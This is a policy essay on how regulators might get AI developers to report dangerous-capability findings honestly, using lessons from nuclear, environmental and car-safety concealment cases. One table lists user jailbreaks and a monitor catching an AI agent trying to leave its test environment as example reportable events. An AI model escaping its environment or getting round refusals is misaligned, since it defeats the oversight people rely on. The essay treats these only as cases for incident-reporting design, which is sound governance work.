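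Over three months FirstEnergy's staff sent the NRC five letters arguing that the plant was safe. The company later admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements. In one letter, staff claimed to have inspected the whole lid in 1996, but the inspection openings were too small and badly placed for a camera to see all of it. In another, they claimed to have cleaned the lid in 2000, but they had left substantial deposits of boric acid, which leaks from the cooling water and can corrode steel. A calculation of the plant's accident risk also assumed that the 1996 inspection was complete.

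In November 2001 a senior official at the NRC told the commissioners he intended to order the plant to close by the end of the year, because FirstEnergy had not justified a delay. The NRC instead let it run until 16 February 2002. On 7 March workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's auditors, explains that acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, probably over several years. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the cooling water, and it had begun to bulge.

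The NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay was largely meant to save FirstEnergy money. The commission's chairman rejected this in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), replying that the agency's specialists had unanimously found no significant safety concern, that the cracks were as they had predicted, and that they had not known about the corrosion. But the specialists had relied on FirstEnergy's false account of its inspections. The GAO also found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even the NRC's estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepts.

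FirstEnergy did not admit to knowing about the hole, but its staff knew they had not inspected the reactor properly and told the NRC that they had. All three failures that tempt AI developers were present in some form: staff did incomplete inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000, engineers wrote analyses to justify running the reactor with acid still on the lid, and the company then hid these shortcomings from the NRC. A duty to report known damage would not have exposed these failures, because nobody had found the damage. The rule FirstEnergy broke requires everything an operator tells the NRC to be complete and accurate.

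The NRC (2006) called its $5.45 million fine against FirstEnergy the largest in its history. Only $450,000 of that was for misleading the agency about the cleaning and inspection, according to EHS Today's *Former FirstEnergy Employees Banished from Nuclear Industry*. FirstEnergy also agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and a grand jury indicted two employees and a contractor. The plant stayed shut for two years. The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) puts the cost of a new lid, other changes and replacement electricity at about $605 million.

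FirstEnergy's staff misled the NRC to delay a shutdown by about three months. An AI developer facing a long halt would have far more at stake. The NRC had also required operators either to inspect or to show that waiting was safe. Such a rule gives a company a reason to exaggerate how carefully it has checked.

### What carries over to AI

A pilot who reports a mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) spends a few minutes on a form and gains some protection from punishment. Both the pilot and the aircraft can fly again the next day. But an AI company that reports a dangerous capability may have to stop its work, even if it is immune from punishment.

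Removing names from reports of dangerous capabilities would not work either. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusually capable model would often identify its developer. An authority also can't restrict a model without knowing whose it is.

Companies can still report some AI information through a system like ASRS. A useful way to judge which information is suitable is to ask how much a truthful report would harm the company that made it.

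| Information | Closer to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A user finds a way round a model's refusals | Aviation | Other developers can check their own models, and the fix rarely requires a halt |
| A monitor stops an AI agent from leaving its test environment | Aviation | This is a near miss, and the safeguard worked |
| A model does surprisingly well on one small test | Aviation | The result is too weak to justify a restriction, but several developers may have seen something similar |
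| A model reaches a threshold | Davis-Besse | The report triggers the restriction |
| A developer can no longer rule out a danger | Davis-Besse | The report may trigger a restriction, so the developer has reason to sound more certain |
| A developer describes how thoroughly it tested | Davis-Besse | The authority relies on the description when it decides whether work may continue |

Of the things an AI developer might report, a failed safeguard is most like the warning that never reached TWA. Methods for getting round one model's refusals often work on other companies' models, so every developer benefits from hearing about them early. The body that received these reports could leave out the company's name. It would work best if, like NASA, it had technical skill and no power to punish. It would have less to offer individual researchers, because they have no licence to lose and are more likely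 to fear their employer, who is not bound by a regulator's promise of immunity.

A developer might report five worrying results separately as minor events and never say that together they amount to a finding that its model is over the threshold. It might also report a clear finding through the confidential system and claim to have done its duty, much as Southwest used its disclosure. The authority could prevent this by treating findings as ASRS treats accidents, which get no immunity and go to the authorities with names attached. It would then need to impose a separate duty to report findings and check the developer's account of its tests.

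### What the California Report took from aviation

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked academics and policy specialists for advice on governing AI. Their paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), supported a system for reporting harm and other adverse events after a model's release. It cited ASRS as an example of how confidentiality can encourage people to report. It suggested that reporting be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, and that government agencies could share anonymised lessons with the rest of the industry. California's SB 53, signed later in 2025, requires frontier developers to report some safety incidents.

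Bommasani and colleagues noted that compliance with such a system can be low even when reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. A company can't report events that it isn't equipped to notice. The researchers advised starting with a short list of clearly defined harms, because important reports may get lost among trivial ones if the criteria are too broad. They also warned that agencies need staff to investigate the reports they receive, and cited an estimate that ten years of compulsory cyber-incident reporting would cost billions of dollars.

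Their most important caveat for capability findings is that reporting may work better when those who report share an interest in fixing the problem, or when the law offers a safe harbour or another incentive. Developers share an interest in hearing about failed safeguards. They have much less in common with an authority that may halt their work, and a safe harbour would protect them only from punishment, not from restrictions. The proposed system also covers events after release, whereas a developer may find a dangerous capability months before release.

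One suggestion would give developers a reason to test before release. Bommasani and colleagues would consider excusing a developer from some compulsory reports if it had tested its model sufficiently and published a summary of the results. An authority would have to check the summaries, since a company can make its inspections sound more thorough than they were, as FirstEnergy did in its letters.

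## Self-audit and disclosure in environmental law

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can't inspect every site, so it offers lower penalties to companies that audit themselves and report the violations they find. A separate law requires chemical companies to report evidence that their products are dangerous, even if they have broken no other rule. This law is closer to a duty for AI developers to report dangerous capabilities, and in 1991 EPA had to offer an amnesty to get companies to obey it.

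### What EPA waives and what it keeps

EPA issued its offer to companies, the Audit Policy, in 1995 and revised it in 2000. It was still in use in 2025, according to *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025), a law firm's guide. A civil penalty for an environmental violation usually has two parts. One reflects the gravity of the violation, and the other takes back what the company gained from it. EPA waives the whole gravity part if the company meets the nine conditions in EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing*:

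- it found the violation through regular audits or a similar system;
- it was looking voluntarily, and not doing monitoring that the law already required;
- it told EPA within 21 days;
- it did so before the government or somebody suing the company prompted it;
- it corrected the violation, normally within 60 days;
- it took steps to prevent a repeat;
- the violation was not part of a repeated pattern;
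- the violation had not caused serious harm and was not likely to;
- it cooperated with EPA.

A company that finds a violation by chance but meets the other eight conditions still gets a 75% reduction in the gravity part of its penalty. EPA generally won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that qualifies.

EPA normally still collects the other part of the penalty, which covers money saved by delaying or avoiding pollution controls and any advantage over law-abiding competitors. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) explain why, using the example of a factory whose chimney EPA checks every December. If EPA waived the whole penalty, the company could switch off the scrubber that cleans its smoke in January, pretend to discover this in November, report it, and keep the money it had saved.

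An AI authority could apply the same principle to a developer that hid a finding for three months and then confessed. If the restriction would have cost the developer $200 million a month, the authority could waive the penalty for concealment but still collect up to $600 million, the developer's gain from the delay. That gain would be hard to calculate, because much of it would be a lead over competitors. Collecting it would also make developers less willing to confess.

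Two of EPA's conditions would cause problems if the policy were adapted for AI. The first excludes violations that could cause serious harm. A dangerous capability could do so almost by definition, so the authority would have to drop this exclusion or the offer would cover very little. The second requires that the discovery be voluntary, which would rule out findings from tests that the law required developers to run. This problem is less serious, since the offer would still reward developers for running tests that regulators had not thought of.

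### Why companies avoid looking

The Coors Brewing Company paid for a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors reported the emissions to the state, which then sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, note that the state would never have known about the emissions without the company's own investigation.

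They argue that companies look too little for their own environmental violations because looking makes punishment more likely. Arlen saw the same problem in companies that police their own staff.

Suppose a leak does $10 million of harm. The authority has a 50% chance of discovering it if the company has audited itself, but only a 10% chance if it hasn't. A $20 million fine gives a company that knows about the leak the right incentive to repair it, because leaving it would cost the company $10 million on average, the same as the harm. If the repair costs $4 million, the company will make it. But a company that doesn't audit itself would pay only $2 million in fines on average, so it does better not to audit, and the leak continues.

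Pfaff and Sanchirico would set a higher fine, $100 million in this example, for companies that did not investigate. Their expected fine would also be $10 million, because the chance of discovery is only 10%. Looking for leaks would then not raise a company's expected fines, and a company that finds this one saves $6 million by repairing it. A company that audited itself would pay one fifth of the higher fine because its audit made discovery five times as likely. Unlike EPA, Pfaff and Sanchirico would give it the lower fine even if it neither repaired nor reported the leak.

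An authority often can't tell how hard a company looked for violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore suggest basing the fine on what the authority can observe: how it learned of the violation, whether the company disclosed it, and whether the company corrected it. For example, the fine would be lower if the authority found the violation in the company's own audit files.

This last idea would be awkward to apply to AI. A developer's test records might be the only way an authority learned of a dangerous capability, which would favor a lower fine. But the same records would prove that the developer knew about the capability and hid it. An authority that wants developers both to test and to report would do better to raise the penalty for missing tests than to lower the penalty for concealment.

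### What companies confess

EPA has cited the number of disclosures as proof that the Audit Policy works. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 sites. In a later version of *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) examined what the companies had disclosed, comparing 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 cases that EPA had brought in the usual way.

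| | Audit Policy | EPA's usual enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation | $5,674 | $17,800 in cases within EPA; $527,236 in court cases |

The Audit Policy fines in this comparison are the amounts EPA proposed before any reduction, so they roughly measure how serious the violations were. Pfaff and Sanchirico also found lower fines in Audit Policy cases when they compared violations of the same law, except for the Clean Air Act, for which they had only four Audit Policy fines. In one case that EPA publicised, the telephone company GTE had committed 511 violations by failing to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites.

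The way EPA calculates the reduction may explain part of the pattern. Let x be the gravity part's share of the total penalty, and p the chance that EPA will discover the violation anyway. A company that confesses pays the remaining share, 1 − x, while one that keeps quiet pays the whole penalty with probability p. Confessing is cheaper if

x > 1 − p

The gravity part of GTE's penalty was $2.38 million, about 98% of the total, while its gain from the violations was only $52,264. Confessing therefore lowered its expected penalty if EPA had more than about a 2% chance of discovering the violations. If a factory saved so much money by not treating its waste water that the gravity part was only 20% of its penalty, it would have a financial reason to confess only if it thought discovery was more than 80% likely.

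Companies may also disclose small violations to distract inspectors from large ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico consider this possible but have no direct evidence of it. The risk of lawsuits may also discourage companies from disclosing emissions, because a company that admits to an emission may have more to fear from private plaintiffs than one that admits to a missing form. Companies may also disclose more missing forms than leaks because missing forms are easier to find.

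An AI authority should not judge a disclosure policy by the number of reports developers submit. They might send hundreds about late paperwork and minor safeguard failures but none about a model that has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold.

### Inspectors and the offer

Companies might disclose violations because EPA's offer is attractive, or because they expect an inspector to catch them. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that both matter. Facilities were more likely to disclose under the Audit Policy if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. AI developers currently have little reason to expect an inspector, so an offer of immunity alone would probably lead to fewer disclosures than EPA gets.

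Disclosure may also help an authority decide whom to trust. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better and improved their environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from these facilities, which seems to have been justified on average. But in a 2008 working paper from the same project, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of these effects only at facilities with clean records.

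Reducing inspections of an AI developer because of one candid report would therefore be risky, especially since new companies have no long record to check. Short's later work with Toffel supports this conclusion. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that companies keep their promises to police themselves more because regulators are watching than because regulators threaten them.

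EPA has also struggled to check the disclosures it receives. In 2022 its inspector general found that it lacked adequate controls for spotting possible crimes and imminent dangers in disclosures made through its electronic system, according to Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations*.

### The amnesty for unreported chemical studies

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 applies to anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. If a company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment, it must tell EPA immediately.

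But the Act did not require companies to test a chemical before selling it. EPA could order tests only after making a case that they were needed, and by 2005 it had ordered them for fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began reviewing them. Hiding a bad test result was illegal, but for 40 years, until Congress made testing orders easier to issue in 2016, a company could usually choose not to test at all without breaking the law.

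Companies that had tested also found reasons not to report. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) says that some were "wrongly discounting" serious results. A company might find tumours in laboratory animals and decide that the evidence as a whole did not show a danger. It might dismiss birth defects because the dose had also made the mothers ill, or a toxic effect because the chemical was still in development and the company thought nobody was exposed to it.

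EPA replied that companies should report such results without further evaluation. Information can reasonably support a conclusion without proving it, and is usually available before proof is. Companies should not weigh the danger against the chemical's economic benefits before reporting.

Companies accused EPA of changing its interpretation of the law and said its very high penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. EPA denied changing its interpretation but offered a one-time amnesty. Companies that joined had to search their files for unreported studies and submit them. Each company paid $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. EPA warned that it would actively pursue companies that did not join.

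The cap meant that a company with more than 166 animal studies to report paid nothing for the rest. Companies also had a reason to report studies when they were unsure whether they had to, because EPA could still impose its ordinary penalties if it later decided that they had wrongly withheld one. If that penalty was $600,000, for example, paying $6,000 to report a study made sense whenever the chance of being penalized for withholding it was above 1%.

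Three months later EPA softened the terms. The original agreement required companies to accept that each late study was a violation. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991) let them neither admit nor deny this, and gave them until February 1992 to finish, with extensions for those with many files. EPA also promised a guide based on about 150 earlier reports, because it worried that companies would submit a "data dump" instead of using scientific judgement.

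Under the amnesty, companies submitted thousands of studies they had not reported. This is good evidence that many companies can fail to meet a legal duty for more than a decade, and that a low and predictable penalty can lead them to disclose hidden results, though it does not show that they disclosed their worst ones.

### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 it tested the blood of workers there and found that PFOA had passed from at least one pregnant woman to her fetus. By 1991 it knew that PFOA was in local drinking water at levels above the company's own guideline. EPA learned of this in 2001 from a lawyer representing local residents.

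EPA brought a case against DuPont in 2004, partly for breaking section 8(e). The company settled the next year without admitting liability. It paid a $10.25 million penalty and agreed to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects, compared with annual sales of more than $25 billion. EPA called the penalty the largest administrative penalty it had ever won under an environmental law.

Under the 1991 amnesty, DuPont could have disclosed the blood results for a fine of no more than $15,000. But disclosure could also have led to lawsuits and pressure to stop using a valuable chemical, which could have cost the company far more. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,550 injury claims over PFOA. An amnesty that limits only the regulator's fine does not reduce those other costs, and a $10 million penalty for withholding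 the results does little to offset them.

### An amnesty for old AI results

A new law on dangerous capabilities could copy the amnesty by giving developers perhaps six months to search their records, hand over old test results and pay a small fixed sum. As with leniency, the law would first have to impose a duty that developers could be punished for breaking.

Such an amnesty would work best for retired models, since no product would have to come off the market. An authority could compare early warnings with what the models later proved able to do, and find out how often developers had explained them away. But a newer model can usually do most of what its predecessor could, so admitting that an old model gave expert help with a pathogen would raise questions about the current one.

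The comparison with chemicals is much weaker for a current model, because a developer that hands over a finding may have to halt work at once, while a section 8(e) report did not automatically restrict anything. To restrict a chemical, EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and then write a rule, which was very difficult. In October 1991, while companies were still searching their files, a federal court overturned most of EPA's ban on asbestos. A company could therefore hand over a study and expect to keep making the chemical.

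The standard for reporting may be more useful to copy than the amnesty. A rule could list results that developers must report without first deciding whether the model is over a threshold, such as a model without safeguards completing one of the hardest steps in making a weapon. Developers would then find it harder to interpret results in their own favor. The rule would probably also have covered Anthropic in May 2025, when the company could no longer rule out a serious danger but had no proof of one. Reports would have to lead to further tests before any restriction. Otherwise, developers would still have the same reason to avoid producing the listed results.

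### A safe harbour for auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safe harbour as part of a larger plan for outside audits of AI companies. Governments and developers would protect people who do safety research and audits in good faith, provided auditors follow established best practices. The protection should not create a "liability gap", for example by leaving victims with nobody to claim from when an auditor misses a serious danger.

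EPA's policy protects a company from penalties for violations it finds, while this safe harbour would mainly protect outside testers. A tester who tries to make a model help with a cyberattack may be breaking the developer's terms of use, and might hold back for fear of being sued or losing access.

The safe harbour would also make outside testing more common. Developers would then have less reason to avoid testing their own models, since outsiders might find a dangerous capability anyway.

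The safe harbour would not protect a developer from lawsuits based on its own test results. By 2000, 21 US states had addressed the same problem in environmental law by keeping companies' audit documents out of court, and some also gave companies immunity. The EPA opposed such laws as "secrecy and amnesty". An AI version would have to be narrower, because the authority needs to see the results. It could bar private plaintiffs from using a test result that the developer had promptly reported to the authority. Plaintiffs could still sue over any harm and prove it with other evidence, but some victims would lose the best evidence that the developer had known about the danger.

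## Penalties for hiding safety defects

US car-safety law, like the chemicals law that DuPont broke, punishes companies for hiding a danger. A carmaker that finds a dangerous defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and repair every affected vehicle for free. The report therefore triggers an expensive recall, much as an AI developer's report might trigger a halt.

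### Firestone and the TREAD Act

In the 1990s Firestone made tyres for the Ford Explorer, a sport-utility vehicle. The tread could peel off, and when it did the Explorer often rolled over. *Don't TREAD on Me* (McDonald, 2001) recounts that claims against Firestone mounted from 1996 and that Ford's dealers in the Middle East reported similar failures from mid-1997. Ford began replacing the tyres in 16 foreign countries in 1999. Neither company told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and no law required them to. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, Ford called the replacement a "customer notification enhancement action" and carried it out without Firestone, which feared that a recall would have to be reported to NHTSA.

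NHTSA also ignored a warning from the insurer State Farm, which told it about 21 tyre failures in 1998. It opened a formal investigation only in May 2000, after a Houston television station had reported on fatal crashes. Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres that August. By October 2001 NHTSA had counted 271 deaths in accidents involving the tyres.

Within three months of the recall, Congress passed the *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act* (2000). The act gave manufacturers five working days to report a foreign recall of any product similar to one they sell in the United States. It also raised the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations from less than $1 million to $15 million.

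The Act's main innovation was requiring carmakers to report early-warning data. NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting* lists what large carmakers must send every quarter, including counts of complaints and warranty claims, claims for deaths and injuries, and reports from their own staff about faults in the field. They must send these whether or not they think anything is wrong. But NHTSA can't demand information a manufacturer doesn't have, so the Act doesn't require manufacturers to look for defects.

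An older rule, NHTSA's *49 C.F.R. Part 573*, covers defects that a manufacturer has recognised. The manufacturer must report a defect within five working days after it "has been determined to be safety related", but can send missing details later.

The TREAD Act also sets a prison term of up to 15 years for anyone who falsifies or withholds required information with the specific intention of misleading NHTSA, but only if the defect has already killed or seriously injured someone. An AI law with the same condition would miss most findings, because developers are supposed to find dangerous capabilities before anyone gets hurt.

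People can avoid the criminal penalty if they did not know that their violation would lead to a serious accident and they correct the record within the 30 days allowed by the regulation (reproduced by FindLaw). They must sign a document that identifies each false or missing report and supply the correct information. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) reports that nobody had used this safe harbour since it began in 2000.

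One likely reason is that the safe harbour removes only a remote risk of prison and leaves the company facing the recall, civil penalties and lawsuits. It also doesn't cover older offences, such as fraud, which prosecutors have preferred in the biggest car-safety cases.

The civil penalty was small too. Rothberg, Bass and Thompson (2001), in *Firestone Tire Recall*, cite an investment bank's estimate that the recall and lawsuits would cost between $719 million and $2.7 billion. By the earlier formula, a company facing a $15 million penalty for hiding a $719 million problem would gain by reporting it only if it thought discovery was at least 98% likely. But delay has other costs, since more crashes bring more lawsuits.

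### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors (GM) sold millions of small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. If the driver's knee bumped the key, it could stop the engine and disable the power steering, power brakes and airbags. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that a Chevrolet Cobalt stalled this way on GM's test track in 2004. GM told NHTSA about the defect in February 2014. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) puts the toll at 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

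GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long. He found that engineers knew about the stalling but did not consider it a safety problem, because they thought a driver could still steer to the side of the road. For years they did not realise that the switch also turned off the airbags, while other GM staff struggled to explain why airbags had failed to open in crashes. Valukas (2014) notes in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that one committee brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the car so that somebody would notice such connections.

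Nobody took charge of the problem. According to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*, Valukas wrote that the switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees" but that he could not work out who made the decisions. Staff described a "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. Some took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any.

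GM also taught its staff to avoid alarming words. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* describes a 2008 presentation in which GM told them to replace "problem" with "issue, condition, matter" and "defect" with "does not perform to design". CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that a 2005 draft bulletin about the switch warned that cars could "stall", but GM removed the word from the version it sent to dealers and NHTSA.

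The last weeks before GM's recall show how a company can control its own reporting deadline. According to NHTSA (2014), the responsible GM team met on 17 December 2013 but did not agree to report the defect until its next meeting, on 31 January. GM notified NHTSA on 7 February, exactly five working days later, so it was on time counting from its formal decision. Prosecutors counted from spring 2012, when some staff knew that the switch could stop airbags from opening, which made GM about 20 months late.

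GM's civil penalty was $35 million, about two hours' revenue for the company. It was the most the law then allowed, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *General Motors agrees to pay maximum $35 million penalty* called it a record. In 2015 GM paid another $900 million, about two days' revenue, to settle criminal charges, but prosecutors charged no individuals.

A larger penalty might not have changed the engineers' minds, since Valukas did not find that they had weighed a fine against the cost of a recall. But it might have given GM's directors a reason to build a system that connected stalling engines with failed airbags. NHTSA tried to require something similar in its settlement with GM. Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA and GM Agree to Resolve Timeliness Claims* explains that GM may no longer wait to identify the exact cause or a remedy before making a safety decision. An AI rule could similarly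 forbid developers from delaying a report while they investigate why a model has a dangerous ability.

### Toyota and Takata

Toyota's concealment was more deliberate. In August 2009, a floor mat trapped the accelerator of a Lexus in California, causing a crash that killed four people. Toyota recalled the mats in several models and told the public that it had dealt with the root cause. But the recall left out the Corolla, which Toyota's engineers had found to be especially prone to the same problem.

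Toyota was also hiding a second defect, an accelerator pedal that could stick. In September 2009 it sent repair instructions to distributors in Europe and Canada. It planned to change the pedal in American cars too, then cancelled the change. Managers told staff to inform the supplier by word of mouth to avoid a paper trail. Toyota recalled the American cars in January 2010.

Toyota paid NHTSA $48.8 million in 2010 for reporting defects late. In 2014 it admitted misleading consumers and paid $1.2 billion to avoid prosecution. In early 2010 it had expected the recalls and lost sales to cost about $2 billion, so the 2014 penalty was, unusually, of the same order of magnitude as those losses. But the penalty came more than four years after the concealment and equalled less than two days of Toyota's revenue.

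Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators that could explode and throw metal fragments at the driver. From about 2000 its staff gave carmakers false test results. One engineer ended a 2006 email about altering data with "Happy Manipulating!!!". Executives kept withholding the real results after inflators had started killing people, and the company disciplined nobody for the falsification until 2015.

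In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to fraud and agreed to pay $1 billion, roughly a sixth of its annual revenue. Only $25 million of this was a fine, with $125 million for injured people and $850 million for carmakers. Takata filed for bankruptcy a few months later, leaving carmakers to pay for much of the largest recall in history, which covered about 67 million airbag inflators in the United States alone. Prosecutors would have collected little more from Takata even if the penalty had been much larger. They indicted three executives, but all three were in Japan and never stood trial in the United States.

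| Company | Main government penalties | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GM | $35m (2014) and $900m (2015) | All its recalls in 2014, for this and other defects, cost about $4.1bn |
| Toyota | $48.8m (2010) and $1.2bn (2014) | It expected recalls and lost sales to cost about $2bn |
| Takata | $70m (2015), with more if it broke the settlement, and $1bn (2017), mostly compensation | Its annual revenue was about $6bn |
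| Cruise | $2.1m in total (2024) | Its operating loss in 2023 was about $2.7bn |

### Cruise

Cruise, a GM subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Its case is the closest to that of an AI developer because the company withheld information about what its software had done, and the regulator could stop it from operating.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing the street and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

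Cruise's staff watched the video overnight. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. The staff at those meetings planned to rely on the full video to show officials what had happened. They did not mention the dragging, and in some meetings a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it. Cruise also left the dragging out of written crash reports to NHTSA.

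California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) heard about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars because it considered the cars unsafe and believed Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise insisted it had shown the DMV the full video. The state's Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers the same day, and Cruise soon halted its driverless cars nationwide.

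The chief executive resigned in November. In December the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off about 900 people, nearly a quarter of its staff. The fines arrived much later:

- In June 2024 the Public Utilities Commission approved a $112,500 penalty.
- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports.
- In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid $500,000 under an agreement that let it avoid prosecution.

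In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. It blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

The fines together equaled about seven hours of Cruise's 2023 operating losses, so they can hardly have been the deterrent. Losing the permits was far more expensive, and Cruise fell further behind its rivals every month it was off the road. It is unclear how much of that loss was a punishment for concealment. In August 2023, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV had asked the company to halve its fleet but let it keep operating. If Cruise had reported candidly in October, the DMV might have set a similar limit, or it might have suspended the permits anyway because the car had driven with a person underneath it.

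The threat of losing its permits did not make Cruise candid, even though the video and the number of people who knew made discovery almost certain. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the staff had not meant to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to officials. Staff were preoccupied with correcting news stories that implied their taxi had hit the woman first. A company in that state isn't weighing penalties, so a larger one would influence it mainly by persuading managers to set up a careful reporting process beforehand.

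An AI authority could threaten a longer restriction only if it had the power to impose one. California's regulators could stop Cruise within a day because its taxis needed permits. An AI authority with similar power could keep a model restricted until outsiders had repeated every test its developer had misreported. Safety would justify this, because the authority could no longer rely on the developer's own results.

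### Proving what a company knew

The duty to report a defect begins when somebody knows, or should know, about it. To punish a company for concealment, an authority may have to prove what people were thinking years earlier. The company can make this harder by dividing the facts among many employees, writing vaguely or avoiding obvious questions.

Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, a principle called wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court required that a person believe a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. If an AI company's head of research saw a model give expert help with a pathogen in an informal trial, then cancelled the full test to avoid a finding, that would probably count as wilful blindness. Running a careless test without suspecting anything would not count.

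A "should have known" standard is broader because liability depends on what a careful company would have concluded from the same evidence. US car law already applies it to some extent. McDonald explains that a manufacturer can have a duty to notify NHTSA when it should have determined that there was a defect, and that courts don't let manufacturers avoid this duty by declining to reach a conclusion. Applied to AI, this standard would cover a developer that interpreted a clear result too favorably, and perhaps one that made little effort to elicit dangerous capabilities.

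The drawback of a negligence standard is that courts may judge in hindsight. A court that knew what later testers got GPT-4 Turbo to do might call the first testers careless, so the standard should be based on the testing methods available at the time. It would also be fairer to punish negligence with fines and reserve prison for people who knew about the defect.

When no single employee knew enough to show that a company knew it was breaking the law, a court may let the jury combine what different employees knew. The court did so in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the legally required reports. On that reasoning, GM knew about its defect once one group understood the switch and another understood the airbags. Courts have been much more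 reluctant to combine employees' knowledge to prove that a company intended to deceive.

None of these doctrines helps much against a developer that never tested and had no particular reason to suspect a problem. To penalize such a developer, the law would need to impose a duty to test.

### Collecting raw data instead

A duty to send raw data avoids most disputes over what a company knew. Over more than a decade, Honda omitted about 1,700 claims of death and injury from its early-warning reports. NHTSA had to show only that the claims were missing, not that anybody at Honda knew of a defect. In 2015 Honda paid $70 million for this and other omissions, twice what GM had paid NHTSA over the ignition switch. Similarly, a rule requiring Cruise to send the full recording of any injury would have prevented the dispute over what officials saw.

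An AI developer could send the authority the results of every dangerous-capability evaluation each month, whether or not it thought a model was near a threshold. Each result would come with the model version, the tools used and the time staff spent on elicitation. The authority could then compare the results with the developer's computing records to look for missing tests.

Carmakers receive complaints without seeking them, but most evidence about an unreleased AI model exists only if its developer runs a test. Raw data would therefore be of little help against a developer that avoids testing. Developers still accumulate some useful records, such as training loss, scores on ordinary benchmarks and logs of how staff use the model.

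An authority can also fail to understand the data it receives. From 2003 to 2013, GM sent NHTSA about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the cars it later recalled, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015). The supporting documents included a Wisconsin state trooper's report that identified the ignition switch as the likely reason the airbags had not opened in a fatal crash. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report in 2007 and missed the connection. GM had classified the crash as involving none of the components on NHTSA's list.

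The auditors found that NHTSA gave manufacturers 24 reporting categories for cars with more than 15,000 parts, and little guidance on using them. Some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid reporting a fire. NHTSA had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records and relied on what one official called an "honor system". One employee screened about 330 consumer complaints a day while spending half his time on other work, and set aside about 90% of them.

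An AI authority would have far fewer companies and products to watch, but a single evaluation can produce thousands of pages of transcripts. The authority would need a standard format, staff who could rerun some of the tests, and regular inspections of the original records.

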